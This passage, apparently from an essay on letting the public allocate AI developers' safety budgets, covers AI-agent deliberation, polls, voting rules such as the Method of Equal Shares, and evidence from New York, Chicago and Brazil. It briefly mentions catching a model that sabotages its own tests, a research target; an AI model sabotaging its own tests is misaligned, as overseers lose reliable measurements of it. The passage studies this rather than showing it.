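In a real process with money at stake, an organised group would quickly learn this and tell its members to use long-winded, stubborn agents. Everyone else would have to do the same or lose influence. Fixed limits on message length and a random speaking order would remove some of the advantage, but it is harder to stop people from telling their agents not to compromise. Eighty percent of participants were moderately or extremely worried about manipulation.

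The experiment also differed greatly from a participatory budget. Participants had no real money to allocate, so they lost nothing by choosing carelessly and had no reason to lobby each other. They did not deliberate together either, and in direct discussion each participant was the only human among five debaters. This is a serious weakness because AI models are not neutral. Landemore cites an investigation by The Economist that compared 25 leading models with people in 88 countries and found that the models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average person's. The priorities were mostly broad policies, such as higher taxes on AI companies, rather than research projects that a developer could fund.

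### Secrecy and speed

Anthis and colleagues suggest that agents could discuss confidential information that companies can't share with the public, though they didn't test this. An agent might read the results of a secret test and move its owner's money from work against deepfakes to work against biological weapons. But the owner couldn't see the evidence, so they couldn't tell whether the agent had reasoned well, misunderstood the test or followed the company's wishes. If the company ran the agents, people would have little reason to trust them.

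A small panel of people drawn by lot is a better way to handle secrets. American grand jurors already hear evidence in secret and keep it to themselves. A panel at an AI developer could sign confidentiality agreements, read test results, question staff and publish its allocation with as many of its reasons as was safe. An open vote by thousands of people can't work this way, which is another reason to prefer a lottery for the most sensitive choices. Much of what companies keep secret protects their business more than public safety. For example, a developer could disclose what share of its computing power goes to safety research without helping attackers.

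The need for speed is a strong reason not to put emergencies to a vote, but most research priorities aren't emergencies. A company already plans its staff and computing power months ahead, so the public could take part in an annual plan that leaves some resources unallocated for dangers that appear later. Deliberation can also be quick. The 2023 forum took a weekend in October, although the published results are dated the following April.

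Landemore wants to go much faster. In a single week, Anthropic used an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries about their hopes for AI, and she proposes that the largest AI companies run similar interviews worldwide. People would then correct the results through slower discussions and, eventually, citizens' assemblies. Her plan is sensible for questions such as what AI should never do, but it is less suited to allocating a budget, because a quick interview gives people no time to learn what the options cost or to hear from anyone who disagrees.

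### What the public wants

In September 2026, pollsters asked 1,502 registered American voters about AI. Half said it was moving too fast. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that Democrats and Republicans agreed that the public should decide AI's future, not billionaires in Silicon Valley. A new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a politician whom the AI industry had campaigned against, commissioned the poll. If the question offered billionaires as the alternative, few people would have chosen them. More tellingly, AI came last on a list of 13 issues that voters said they cared about, so people may well want the public to be in charge without wanting to give their own time to it.

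Americans have also become less positive about AI. Before deliberating, 49.8 percent of participants in Meta's 2023 forum thought AI had a positive impact on their lives, compared with 38.2 percent in the 2025 forum. Deliberation raised these figures to 54.4 and 47.2 percent, so the drop between forums was 11.6 points before deliberation and 7.2 points after.

People tend to ask the companies for control. The Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports that 94 percent of people who use AI daily at work want a person to step in when it makes a mistake. Three-quarters consider automatic refunds very important when AI causes a financial error. A company could turn wishes like these into projects fairly easily, but it couldn't learn from them how much to spend on, for example, catching a model that sabotages its own tests. Few people would think to mention that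 problem in a survey.

Anthropic compared the public's expectations with those of its staff in *The AI expectations gap*, published in October 2026. Of the employees who responded, 91 percent expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of American adults. Although the public expected slower progress, the two groups largely agreed on what AI could already do, so most of the public isn't ignorant of its current abilities.

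### Disagreements about facts and about values

That gap would affect a budget even if employees and the public cared about the same things. Someone who expects AI to match the best scientists within four years has good reason to spend heavily now on keeping it from designing pathogens, while someone who expects this in 2050 might reasonably put the money into protecting teenagers from harmful chatbots. Staff may be better forecasters because they have seen unreleased models, but people who choose to work at an AI company probably believed in fast progress before they joined.

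Two people can also agree about the risk and still want different budgets. Both might accept that the biology filter's strict setting blocks 760 legitimate questions for each additional dangerous one. A parent whose child has a rare disease might think that is far too many, while a survivor of an epidemic might think it worthwhile. An engineer's training gives no special authority to settle that disagreement.

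Deliberation can help show whether people disagree about facts or values. If their views converge after they hear the same evidence, they probably disagreed at least partly about the facts. In the 2023 forum, the views of people who had used chatbots and people who hadn't generally converged. But Brazilian and American participants moved further apart on whether users should be free to interact with chatbots however they liked within the law. Support fell from 65.3 to 63.7 percent in Brazil and from 46.3 to 41.8 percent in the United States. This looks more like a difference of values, although the two groups deliberated separately and never heard each other's arguments.

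An AI developer could ask participants directly how likely they think each danger is, how bad it would be and what they would give up to prevent it. If staff and the public disagree about how likely a danger is, the company should show its evidence, to a confidential panel if necessary. But the company has no better claim than anyone else to decide how much harm or inconvenience is acceptable.

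## How votes become an allocation

People who have weighed the same evidence may still want different budgets, so participatory budgeting needs a rule for combining their votes into one budget. The same votes can produce different winners under different rules. The rule determines whether a majority gets everything it wants or a minority also gets a share, and whether an expensive project needs more support than a cheap one.

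### Porto Alegre's formula

Porto Alegre used a points formula to divide each kind of spending among its 16 regions. Each region got a grade for how badly it lacked the service, another for its population, and another for how high its residents had ranked the service among their priorities. The city multiplied each grade by a weight and added up the results, and a region's share of all the points was its share of the spending. Wagle and Shah's note for the World Bank, Wagle and Shah (2003), in *Case Study 2*, works through the figures for 1997, when the city planned to pave 20 kilometres of streets:

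| | Extremo Sul | Centro |
|---|---|---|
| Need for paving | 80.21 percent | 0.14 percent |
| Residents | 20,647 | 293,193 |
| Need (weight 3) | 3 × 4 = 12 | 3 × 1 = 3 |
| Population (weight 2) | 2 × 1 = 2 | 2 × 4 = 8 |
| Stated priority (weight 3) | 3 × 4 = 12 | 3 × 0 = 0 |
| Total points, out of 262 for all regions | 26 | 11 |
| Share of the paving | 9.9 percent | 4.2 percent |
| Length paved | 1,985 metres | 840 metres |

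Extremo Sul got more than twice as much paving as the Centro, though the Centro had 14 times as many residents. The budget council set the weights and later changed them. The Inter-American Development Bank's *Assessment of Participatory Budgeting in Brazil* lists weights of 5 for priority, 4 for need and 2 for population. With the same grades, those weights would have given Extremo Sul 38 points and the Centro 12.

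The Centro had almost nothing left to pave and hadn't asked for paving, yet it qualified for 840 metres, mostly because so many people lived there. The formula adds the grades. Multiplying them would have given the Centro no paving, because its grade for priority was zero.

An AI developer could use a similar formula to divide testing money among dangers, grading each danger by its severity, how many people it threatens and how high the public ranks it. Unlike a ballot count, the formula would account for people who never vote. But the weights would matter as much as the votes, so the public would need to set them and understand their effects. Even in Porto Alegre, according to the Bank's assessment, few people outside the departments most involved understood how the city split its budget among themes such as paving and health.

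### Three kinds of ballot

Most participatory budgets now ask people to vote on individual projects. On an approval ballot, the voter chooses up to a fixed number of projects, and every choice counts the same. On a ranked ballot, the voter ranks a fixed number of projects. On a knapsack ballot, the voter can choose any number of projects as long as their total cost fits within the budget.

Approval ballots are easy to fill in, but they show little about how much people want each project. Peters, Pierczyński and Skowron (2020), in *Proportional Participatory Budgeting with Cardinal Utilities*, give an example from one district of Paris in 2019. A €560,000 refurbishment of a sports facility got 775 votes, and €3,000 of materials for a school's board game project got 670. The refurbishment cost 186 times as much but got only 1.15 times as many votes. The board game project did far better in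 votes per euro, but the ballot gave people no way to say that they cared much more about the sports facility.

*Rank, Pack, or Approve* (Gelauff and Goel, 2024) compares the three ballots using real votes from Stanford University's online platform, which has hosted more than 150 budgeting processes. In 17 elections, some voters filled in both an approval ballot and a knapsack ballot for the same projects. The average project they picked on the approval ballot cost more than the average one they picked on the knapsack ballot, by about 4 percent of the total budget. But the most expensive project each voter picked cost about the same on both. Gelauff and Goel attribute this to voters choosing their favourites first, which on a knapsack ballot leaves only enough money for a cheap project.

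Organisers can also affect the result by changing how many projects people may pick. Gelauff and Goel recounted ranked ballots as if each voter could pick one project, and again as if each could pick five. The similarity between the two allocations averaged 0.76, where 1 means that they divide the money in the same proportions.

A knapsack ballot probably suits an AI developer best, because it makes voters work within the same spending limit as the company's managers. Someone who wants a $15 million study of biological weapons and a $10 million study of job losses can't have both from a $20 million budget. Voters on knapsack ballots took longer and were slightly more likely to give up, although cities that chose this ballot may have recruited different people. Knapsack ballots are awkward on paper because voters have to keep adding up costs, but organisers can get a similar result by asking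 voters to rank projects and going down each voter's list until the money runs out.

### The greedy rule

Most cities choose projects with the greedy rule. They rank the projects by votes and fund them from the top until the money runs out. Suppose the budget is $100 and the three most popular projects, in order, cost $70, $50 and $30. The city funds the $70 project and can't afford the $50 one. It then either stops and saves the remaining $30, or skips down the list and funds the $30 project.

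Peters and colleagues use an invented city called Circleville to show the main problem. The city has four districts and $400,000 to spend, and everyone votes for projects in their own district. Northside has the most residents, so its projects get the most votes and take all the money, leaving nothing for the 280,000 people in the other districts.

Many cities avoid this by dividing the money among districts before the vote. That protects neighbourhoods, but it doesn't help cyclists or parents of young children, who live all over the city and can't combine their votes. People who worry about a particular danger from AI are scattered in the same way, so dividing a developer's participatory budget by country would do little for them.

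A minority of voters can also decide how the whole budget is spent. Suppose 1,000 people vote, and 100 of them all vote for the same ten projects, each costing a tenth of the budget. If the other 900 spread their votes so that no other project gets 100, the greedy rule funds only those ten projects. Pierczyński and Skowron (2022) found a milder case in Warsaw's results. If the city had dropped half of its winning cycling projects, which had 32,000 votes, it could have paid for other projects with more than 200,000 votes in total.

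### The Method of Equal Shares

The Method of Equal Shares deals with this by dividing the budget among the voters before it funds anything. Peters, Pierczyński and Skowron (2021), in *Proportional Participatory Budgeting with Additive Utilities*, extended it to projects of different costs from an earlier rule for electing committees. Voters don't handle any money, since the shares exist only in the count, which goes as follows:

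1. Give every voter an equal share of the budget.
2. Drop any project whose supporters don't have enough money left between them to pay for it.
3. For each remaining project, divide the cost as equally as possible among its supporters. Anyone who can't afford an equal part pays whatever they have left, and the others make up the difference.
4. Fund the project with the lowest price per supporter and deduct the payments.
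5. Repeat from step 2 until no project is affordable.

For example, if five people support a €50 project and two of them have only €5 left, those two pay €5 each and the other three pay €13.33 each. In general, if voter i has rᵢ left and gives project c a value of uᵢ(c), the voter pays

pᵢ(c) = min(rᵢ, ρ × uᵢ(c)),

where ρ is the price per unit of value that makes everyone's payments add up to the project's cost. On an approval ballot, uᵢ(c) is 1 for a supporter and 0 for anyone else, so ρ is simply the most that any supporter has to pay.

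Suppose ten people vote on how an AI developer should spend a budget of 100. Six approve two projects on catastrophic risks, and the other four approve a project on how chatbots treat teenagers.

| Project | Cost | Supporters | Greedy rule | Equal Shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk A | 40 | 6 | Wins | Wins, at 6.67 per supporter |
| Catastrophic risk B | 40 | The same 6 | Wins | Loses, since supporters have only 20 left |
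| Chatbots and teenagers | 30 | The other 4 | Loses, since only 20 is left | Wins, at 7.50 per supporter |

The greedy rule funds both catastrophic-risk projects and leaves the other four voters with nothing. Under Equal Shares, each voter starts with 10. Projects A and B tie for the lowest price per supporter, 40 ÷ 6 = 6.67, and a coin toss picks A. Its six supporters then have 3.33 each, or 20 in total, and can't afford B. The other four voters pay 30 ÷ 4 = 7.50 each for the teenagers project. The two winners cost 70, which leaves 30 unspent.

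Leftover money is a common problem. *Method of Equal Shares with Bounded Overspending* (2024) reports that the method alone spends only 45 percent of the budget on average in real elections. Organisers usually raise everyone's share by one unit at a time and rerun the count until the winning projects would cost more than the real budget, then use the last result within budget. This wouldn't help the ten voters, because project B costs 40 and only 30 remains. The developer would have to save the money for the next year or find a cheaper project.

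Cities often use a slightly different version, which can produce different winners. *Explanation of the Method of Equal Shares*, on the method's website, describes a version that picks the affordable project with the most "effective votes" instead of the lowest price per supporter. A supporter who can pay their full share of the price counts as one effective vote, and one who can pay only half of it counts as half a vote. In its example, 11 people have €1,100 to spend. A €700 bike path has seven supporters, six of whom also support a €400 outdoor gym. The bike path wins because it has the most votes. If the lowest price per supporter decided the order, the gym would be chosen first, because it costs €66.67 per supporter and the bike path costs €100. The gym's supporters would then have too little left to pay for the path.

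This choice would matter a good deal to an AI developer. A rule based on effective votes would favor a large test that needs a lot of computing power, while a rule based on price would favor a set of small studies.

### The proportionality guarantee

The Method of Equal Shares guarantees that if a group's share of the budget would pay for a set of projects that all its members approve, at least one member will have at least as many approved projects funded as the set contains. The teenagers project costs 30 percent of the budget and has the support of 40 percent of the voters, so at least one of those four voters must get a project they approve. For the six voters who support the catastrophic-risk projects, the guarantee covers only one project, because the pair costs 80 percent of the budget and the six are 60 percent of the voters.

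Researchers call this guarantee extended justified representation. Let n be the number of voters, b the budget, A(i) the set of projects that voter i approves, and W the set of winners. Take any group of voters S and any set of projects T such that

|S| / n ≥ cost(T) / b, and T ⊆ A(i) for every i in S.

Then at least one voter i in S must have

|A(i) ∩ W| ≥ |T|.

Peters and colleagues prove that the method always satisfies this condition. While everyone in the group still has enough money, the group can buy any project in T with each member paying at most the project's cost divided by the number of members. The rule always takes the lowest price first, so members never pay more for another project while a cheaper one in T is available. Any member who runs out of money has by then paid for at least as many projects as T contains. If nobody runs out, the group gets all of T.

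The promise covers only one member of the group, and extending it to every member is impossible in some elections, even very small ones. A stronger condition, the core, requires that no group could use its own share of the budget to make all its members better off, whether or not they agree on every project. When voters can value some projects more than others, some elections have no result that satisfies the core. The city version based on effective votes also has a guarantee, but it concerns the money spent on a voter's approved projects rather than their number, and it can fall short by up to one project.

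*Robust Proportionality Axioms for Additive Utilities* (Skowron, 2026) extends newer guarantees that protect groups even when their members don't all support the same projects. A computer can quickly check whether a result meets these guarantees. If an AI developer published anonymous ballots, outsiders could check whether the result was fair to minorities without trusting the company's count.

### Results in three towns

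The Polish town of Wieliczka became the first place to use the method, in April 2023. It had 1 million złoty (about €220,000) for environmental projects, and 6,586 people voted. A team that included the method's designers compared the result with what the greedy rule would have chosen from the same votes, in *Wieliczka Zielony Milion ("Green Million") 2023* (2023):

| | Equal Shares | Greedy rule |
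|---|---|---|
| Voters who got none of their choices | 18 percent | 28 percent |
| Winning projects per voter, among those the voter supported | 1.61 | 1.47 |
| Greatest distance from a resident to a winning project | 3.4 km | 6.1 km |

The greedy rule would have funded four projects, with 1,453 votes in total, that were not funded under Equal Shares. The money instead went to 11 others with 2,414 votes in total, and the south of the municipality got projects it would not otherwise have had. This comparison assumes that people would have voted the same way under either rule, which they might not have.

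About half of Wieliczka's voters chose only one project, so if that project lost, the method could not fund anything they had voted for. Świecie, another Polish town, responded by requiring at least three choices when it used the method that September. Seventeen of the 22 projects won, with a budget of 1.07 million złoty. *Świecie 2023* also describes a rule that barred expensive projects with little support by requiring a project's share of the voters to be at least a third of its share of the budget. This excluded one project that would have taken 48.2 percent of the money with the support of 14.7 percent of the voters.

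In June 2023, 1,800 people in Aarau, Switzerland, voted on how to spend 50,000 francs. Each voter had 10 points to distribute among at least three projects. *Aarau Stadtidee 2023* reports that the 17 winners came from every district, while the greedy rule would have chosen only projects that were citywide or in the central district. Most winners were cheap. The city had told people in advance that cheaper projects would need fewer votes, which gave proposers a reason to keep costs down.

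The method can also leave people worse off by some measures. In a simulation with Warsaw's votes, *Higher and more equal voter satisfaction* found that more of the average voter's chosen projects would have won, but slightly less money would have gone to those projects in total. Someone who cared mainly about one large project might reasonably prefer the greedy rule. The greedy rule also doesn't always exclude many people. Among 78,904 Polish ballots counted that way and recorded in Pabulib, a public database of participatory budgeting votes, 92.1 percent included at least one winner.

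### Where AI projects strain the model

The method assumes that a project's value to a voter doesn't depend on which other projects win. Paving one street is usually worth about the same whether or not the city paves another. But a new test for deception in AI models is useless without the computing power to run it, and a second audit of the same safeguard may add very little to the first. An AI developer could combine the test and the computing power into one project, though its supporters might not be able to afford the higher price.

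Skowron (2026), in *A General Theory of Proportionality with Additive Utilities*, offers a partial solution. His rules let organisers specify which combinations of projects are possible, so they could forbid funding the test without the computing power. The rules also cover budgets split into separate funds, which would suit a company that offered cash, chips and staff time. But voters still can't say that two projects are worth more together than the sum of their separate values.

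Under Equal Shares, a developer can more easily block a project by overstating its cost, because the stated cost only has to exceed what the project's supporters can pay, not the whole budget. In the example with ten voters, the four who support the teenagers project have 40 between them, so quoting 41 for a project that costs 30 would rule it out. A project in Wieliczka that cost 50,000 złoty lost because its supporters had 49,998 left. Nobody can estimate the cost of testing a new AI model that precisely. The developer could recount the votes with each project's cost 20 percent higher and then 20 percent lower, and get an outside estimate wherever the change altered the winners.

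Equal Shares also divides the money only among people who vote, so non-voters get no share, even if they would suffer most of the harm. If a chatbot's users voted at much higher rates than everyone else, they would control most of the money. The developer could reserve a share for non-users in proportion to their numbers, but then each of the few who voted would control far more than any user. A formula like Porto Alegre's, which awards points for need, would do more for people who can't vote at all, such as future generations.

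Very unlikely disasters are the hardest case. Suppose one project would cut the yearly chance of an accident that kills 10 million people from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, while another would certainly prevent 100 deaths a year. The accident project would save an average of 5,000 lives a year, 50 times as many, but in nearly every year nobody would see any benefit. Voters could easily prefer the other project. Equal Shares, which aims for fairness among voters rather than preventing the most harm, may even make the problem worse when a majority takes the accident seriously, because it stops them from spending more than their own share on preventing it.

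Weighting each project by the harm it is expected to prevent would give control of the budget to whoever estimated the probabilities. They could make almost any project look vital by multiplying a tiny invented probability by a billion deaths. It would be safer to guarantee a minimum amount of work on catastrophic risks, regardless of the vote.

### Strategic votes and fake accounts

Under Equal Shares, people can gain by leaving a popular project off their ballot. If it wins anyway, they get the benefit and keep their money for other projects. In Wieliczka, supporters of a 100,000-złoty nature trail had 93,900 left when the count reached it. Some of them had already paid a combined 40,000 towards a more popular plan to replant green areas. If about one in six of those people had left the replanting off their ballots, and it had still won, the trail's supporters would have had enough. But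 if too many people try this, the popular project loses, and few voters know enough about other voters' plans to judge the risk.

Strategic voters under the greedy rule have no share to save, so they instead drop projects that might compete with their favourite, or agree on a common list as the 100 voters did in the earlier example. With Equal Shares, those 100 would start with only enough money for one of their ten projects. Equal Shares therefore protects much better against an organised minority than the greedy rule does, including when that minority is a company's own employees or a campaign group that tells its members how to vote.

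Fake accounts are more dangerous because they can turn a minority into a majority. Suppose someone adds ten fake voters to the ten real ones, and all the fakes support a new project costing 50. Each voter's share falls from 10 to 5. The fakes can pay for their project, but the six real voters who support catastrophic-risk projects have only 30 for one that costs 40, and the other four have only 20 for the teenagers project. Raising everyone's share to use up the budget would fund one catastrophic-risk project but not the teenagers project. The greedy rule would do no better, and if the fakes supported two projects costing 50 each, it would give them the entire budget.

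The incentive to cheat grows with the budget. If 100,000 people divided $50 million, each would control $500. Someone who added 1,000 fake accounts could direct about $495,000, and a phone number for each account costs far less than $500. Stanford's platform lets organisers check voters by text message, personal information or individual codes, and remove invalid votes afterwards. It also allows elections with no checks. A city can compare names and addresses with its own records, but an AI developer holding a worldwide vote has no list of eligible voters to check against.

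Individual codes work well when the organisers know whom they have invited, so fake accounts are much less of a problem for a panel drawn by lot. For an open vote, the developer would need a stronger identity check, preferably by an outside body that doesn't pass names to the company. The developer should also wait until that body has checked for duplicate accounts before announcing winners. Under Equal Shares, removing fake voters changes everyone else's share, so the organisers would have to rerun the whole count.

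## Whether spending changes

A sponsor can count every vote correctly, carry out all the winning projects and still spend its money almost exactly as it would have without the vote. If residents vote to repair a school's toilets and the city already planned to repair them, the vote hasn't changed the city's spending. Additionality is the difference between how a sponsor spent its money and how it would have spent it without the public's decision.

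A list of funded projects can't show whether participatory budgeting changed spending, because it leaves out what would have been funded otherwise. In New York, according to Metropolitics, an online journal about cities, the areas that received participatory budgeting money had a 20 percent higher share of minority residents and of families in poverty. This doesn't establish that the process redistributed money, because council members may have favoured the same areas when they chose projects alone.

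Comparing a place with its own past can also mislead. *The Effects of Participatory Budgeting on Municipal Expenditures and Infant Mortality* (Gonçalves 2013) shows that Brazilian municipalities raised the share of their budgets going to health and sanitation from 13 percent in 1990 to 23 percent in 2004, as the country handed more of these services to local government. A city that adopted participatory budgeting in 1995 would probably have shown a large rise even without it. Researchers therefore check whether spending changed more in places that adopted the process than in similar places that did not.

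### New York's council districts

New York council members each have $5 million a year for capital projects in their districts. Hagelskamp and Schleifer explain in *Shifting Priorities* that members who take part put between 20 and 50 percent of this money to a vote and decide how to spend the rest after seeing the result. A member who thinks residents gave too much to schools can offset the excess by giving schools less of the remaining money. The vote therefore changes spending only if the full $5 million is divided differently than it would have been without the vote.

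Districts joined gradually, from 4 of the 51 in the 2013 fiscal year to 31 within six years, so researchers could compare districts that had joined with those that hadn't yet. Shybalkina and Bifulco (2019) did this in *Does Participatory Budgeting Change the Share of Public Funding to Low Income Neighborhoods?*, using a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose yearly funding for poor areas rises by $300,000 in districts that adopt participatory budgeting, and by $200,000 over the same period in districts that haven't yet. The method attributes the extra $100,000 to participatory budgeting. It assumes that funding in the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which is more believable here because the comparison districts eventually joined too.

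Shybalkina and Bifulco found that districts which adopted participatory budgeting increased funding for the second-poorest group of neighbourhoods more than comparison districts did. The poorest group gained nothing.

Calabrese, Williams and Gupta (2020), in *Does Participatory Budgeting Alter Public Spending?*, found that districts with participatory budgeting funded more projects at a lower average cost, but did not move money between areas of spending, such as from parks to health. The total for each district didn't rise either. Calabrese and his co-authors think this fits political patronage, in which a politician spreads money among as many local groups as possible to win their support.

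A simpler possible explanation for the small projects is the limited budget. Calabrese and colleagues acknowledge that members typically put about $1 million to the vote, and that sum can fund more than one or two projects only if they are small. *Does 'participatory budgeting' lead to political patronage?* (2020), a summary from New York University, quotes them calling their evidence of patronage "mostly suggestive."

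Hagelskamp and Schleifer used the same public records, from 2009 to 2018, and found that spending did shift. When a district adopted participatory budgeting, its discretionary spending changed by roughly these amounts a year:

| Area of spending | Average change per district |
|---|---|
| Schools | +$300,000 |
| Public housing | +$250,000 |
| Streets and traffic | +$100,000 |
| Housing preservation and development | −$200,000 |
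| Parks and recreation | −$350,000 |

The two teams disagree partly because they categorized the spending differently. Calabrese and his co-authors combined public housing, which serves the poorest New Yorkers, with preservation and development, which funds affordable housing for people on low to middle incomes. On Hagelskamp and Schleifer's figures, combining a gain of $250,000 with a loss of $200,000 would show a gain of only $50,000, which is easy to miss among the normal variation in a district's budget.

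Combining two kinds of housing can't be the whole explanation, since it wouldn't hide what happened to schools and parks. Hagelskamp and Schleifer also had an extra year of data, which helps with so few districts. Failing to detect a shift is weaker evidence than detecting one, so it seems more likely than not that residents did move some money. The gains come to about $650,000 a year, or 13 percent of a member's $5 million.

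The extra money for public housing is hard to reconcile with Shybalkina and Bifulco's finding that the poorest neighbourhoods gained nothing. Some housing projects may be in areas with slightly higher average incomes, or the new money may have replaced other spending in the same neighbourhoods. It also isn't clear that all the extra money helped. Security cameras were a frequent choice for public housing in the early years, and some residents felt watched rather than protected.

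In confidential interviews that Hagelskamp and Schleifer cite, some council members said they had used their remaining money to fund more of the projects they had seen on the ballot, while others said they had tried to counterbalance the residents' choices. Shybalkina, who studied six districts, also found that members' own incentives strongly influenced what their districts paid for.

City agencies react to votes too. Su (2026), in *Towards a "PB+"*, a memo urging New York's mayor to expand the process, reports that agencies have sometimes used participatory budgeting to make up for budget cuts. In those cases, residents who voted for a repair were replacing money the city had cut. But Su also reports that so many people complained about elementary school toilets during the 2014–15 round that the education department doubled its budget for them from $70 million to $140 million. In another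 district, residents put $250,000 towards making a subway station accessible, knowing the work would cost $15 million, to press the transit authority into paying the rest, which it did.

Those two cases suggest that a small participatory budget can lead to far more spending than the budget itself contains, although funding for the toilets might have increased anyway. Su says that neither of New York's two processes is adequately evaluated, so nobody can tell how often this happens or how often agencies cut their own spending instead.

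More spending also doesn't guarantee a better service. *The impact of pork‐barrel capital funding in schools* (Rothbart, Schwegman and Shybalkina, 2022) found that schools that won a participatory budgeting vote got more money from their council member. It found no evidence that the money improved the schools' finances or performance, and some sign that it interfered with the schools' own budgeting.

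### Chicago's 49th Ward

Each of Chicago's 50 wards had $1.32 million a year for local works. In 2010, one ward began letting residents choose the projects. *Participatory Budgeting in the United States* (Stewart, Miller and colleagues, 2014) compared three years of spending in that ward with spending in the other 49, where elected aldermen chose the projects.

| | 49th Ward | Other wards |
|---|---|---|
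| Roads | 40 percent | 58 percent |
| Sidewalks | 10 percent | 12 percent |
| Safety, such as street lights and cameras | 8 percent | 23 percent |
| Parks and recreation | 24 percent | 3 percent |
| Art, beautification and environment | 8 percent | 1 percent |
| Everything else | 10 percent | 3 percent |

Residents funded community gardens, dog parks, murals and artistic bike racks, most of which a standard guide to city budgeting ranks as low priority. Three nearby wards with similar incomes spent nearly all their money on roads and safety, except that one put $1 million into rebuilding a library. The kind of neighbourhood therefore doesn't seem to explain the difference, but the alderman might. The figures begin in the first year of participatory budgeting, so they can't show whether the ward already spent more on parks than its neighbours did.

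Changing the ballot had a larger effect than the comparison with other wards would suggest. In 2010, residents voted on each street separately, and only one of nine resurfacing projects won. From 2011, the ballot first asked what percentage of the money should go to resurfacing, and the ward used the average answer. Spending on roads rose from 16 percent to 57 percent, then settled at 53 percent, close to the figure for the rest of the city. Someone who won't vote for a stranger's street may well agree that half the budget should go to streets in general, though Stewart and colleagues warn that residents might simply have changed their minds. An AI developer could get a similar jump by asking what share of its money should go to "safety" instead of asking people to vote on individual studies.

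The 49th Ward also shows why researchers need spending records as well as election results. In 2010, residents allocated $102,000 to street resurfacing and $188,292 to sidewalks, but the city spent $216,873 on roads and $166,349 on sidewalks. Resurfacing is routine for the city, while unusual projects such as the bike racks stalled because officials couldn't decide where to put them.

Stewart and colleagues found no clear pattern of money going to white or wealthy areas, even though white residents made up 70 percent of the voters who answered a survey and only 37 percent of the ward. The best-funded area, which received $643,999 over three years, had a modest income and a mixed population. The kinds of projects did differ, with some areas getting playgrounds and gardens and others getting little more than bike lanes and new asphalt.

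### Health spending and infant deaths in Brazil

The evidence for real change is stronger in Brazil, where participatory budgets were larger and needs more basic. At the start of the 1990s, sewers served fewer than a fifth of the country's households, and residents at budget meetings regularly ranked sanitation among their top priorities. Contaminated water is especially dangerous to infants, so if the process moved money into sewers and clinics, infant deaths should have fallen.

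Researchers have tested whether participatory budgeting changes spending using three sets of municipalities. Boulding and Wampler (2010), in *Voice, Votes, and Resources*, studied the 220 largest cities. Gonçalves studied 3,651 municipalities, including small towns. Touchton and Wampler (2014), in *Improving Social Well-Being Through New Democratic Institutions*, studied the larger cities again, using data from a longer period.

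| Study | Years | Effect on spending | Effect on infant deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boulding and Wampler | 1991–2000 | A slightly higher share for health and education | Little evidence of better outcomes on several measures of well-being |
| Gonçalves | 1990–2004 | 2 to 3 percentage points more of the budget for health and sanitation | 1 to 2 fewer deaths per 1,000 infants |
| Touchton and Wampler | 1989–2008 | 6 percent more for health and sanitation, rising to 23 percent after eight years | 11 percent fewer |

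Gonçalves found that total spending per person did not rise with participatory budgeting, so the extra money for health and sanitation came from other parts of the budget. This shift is good evidence that priorities changed. The reduction in deaths was 5 to 10 percent of the 1990 rate, which is large for a change in how a town runs its budget.

Cities chose whether to adopt participatory budgeting, which makes its effect on spending hard to isolate. Gonçalves reports that adopters started out richer and more urban than other municipalities, with better household infrastructure and more educated residents. They also tended to have left-wing mayors. A mayor who wants to give poor people a say over the budget probably also wants to build them clinics, and might have done so without participatory budgeting.

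The studies partly address this problem. After the mid-1990s, only about half of the municipalities that adopted participatory budgeting had Workers' Party mayors, and many Workers' Party mayors never used it. In 2001–04, for example, 78 of the party's 186 municipalities used it, so researchers can partly separate the effect of the process from that of the party. But Gonçalves explains that Workers' Party mayors often held back because their cities were in debt or because they governed in coalition. The mayors who went ahead therefore had more money and fewer political constraints, both of which would help them build sewers even without participatory budgeting.

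Touchton and Wampler matched each yearly observation of a city that used participatory budgeting with one of a city that didn't but was similar in population, wealth, politics and region. That left about 1,100 pairs out of 5,060 observations. Matching can hardly account for differences in how determined the cities' mayors were.

In their data, cities that had used participatory budgeting for less than four years already had lower infant mortality than cities that never adopted it, yet they weren't spending significantly more on health and sanitation. Perhaps the meetings helped officials put clinics in better places, or the new neighbourhood groups that the process encouraged monitored services more closely. These cities may also have been improving for other reasons, so readers should be cautious about this result. The larger effects after eight years have a similar weakness, because cities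 are more likely to keep a process that is going well.

Despite these problems, the process probably had some effect. Spending shifted towards what participants asked for, and health improved on the measure that sanitation should affect soonest. Wampler, Touchton and Kumar report in *How Participatory Budgeting Can Improve Governance & Well-Being* that, among cities with participatory budgeting, infant mortality was lower in those whose rules directed the money to poor neighbourhoods. They also report that municipalities with participatory budgeting collected 34 percent more in local taxes than comparable ones, and that the extra revenue was about as much as they put into the process. If residents paid more because they trusted the city to spend it well, the process raised much of its own funding.

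Randomisation better separates the effects of participatory budgeting from the choice to adopt it. Beuermann and Amelina ran an experiment in rural Russia that randomly assigned settlements to receive help introducing participatory budgeting. The programme raised public participation and local tax revenue, and increased the share of the budget spent on services that residents had named as priorities. But these effects appeared only where local governments already had experience of running their own affairs. A local government with little control over its budget can't give residents much control over it. Similarly, an AI company's safety team couldn't give the public much control over chips and staff that someone else in the company controls.

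### Anthropic's two models

Researchers can compare hundreds of Brazilian cities, but only a handful of companies train the most advanced AI models, and researchers have no equivalent of a death rate for measuring whether safety spending worked. The best test so far of whether public input changes what an AI developer does is Anthropic's 2023 experiment with a chatbot trained on the public's principles, although it concerned rules rather than money. To show what the company would have made without the public, the team also trained a second model on principles that Anthropic had already chosen. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team kept everything else the same, including the data, the number of training steps and the random seeds.

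Both models were trained with Constitutional AI, in which a model compares possible answers against a written list of principles, called a constitution, and is then trained on its own choices. To write the public constitution, the team recruited 1,002 American adults who resembled the population in age, gender, income and region. It excluded people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data.

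Participants voted on statements such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things" on a website called Polis, and could add their own after voting on 30. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. People submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. After moderators removed duplicates, nonsense and ideas that a constitution couldn't put into effect, 275 statements remained.

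The team did not simply take the statements with the most votes. Software sorted participants into two groups according to how they had voted, and each statement received a score for agreement across the groups:

GAC(s) = P(agree | group A, s) × P(agree | group B, s)

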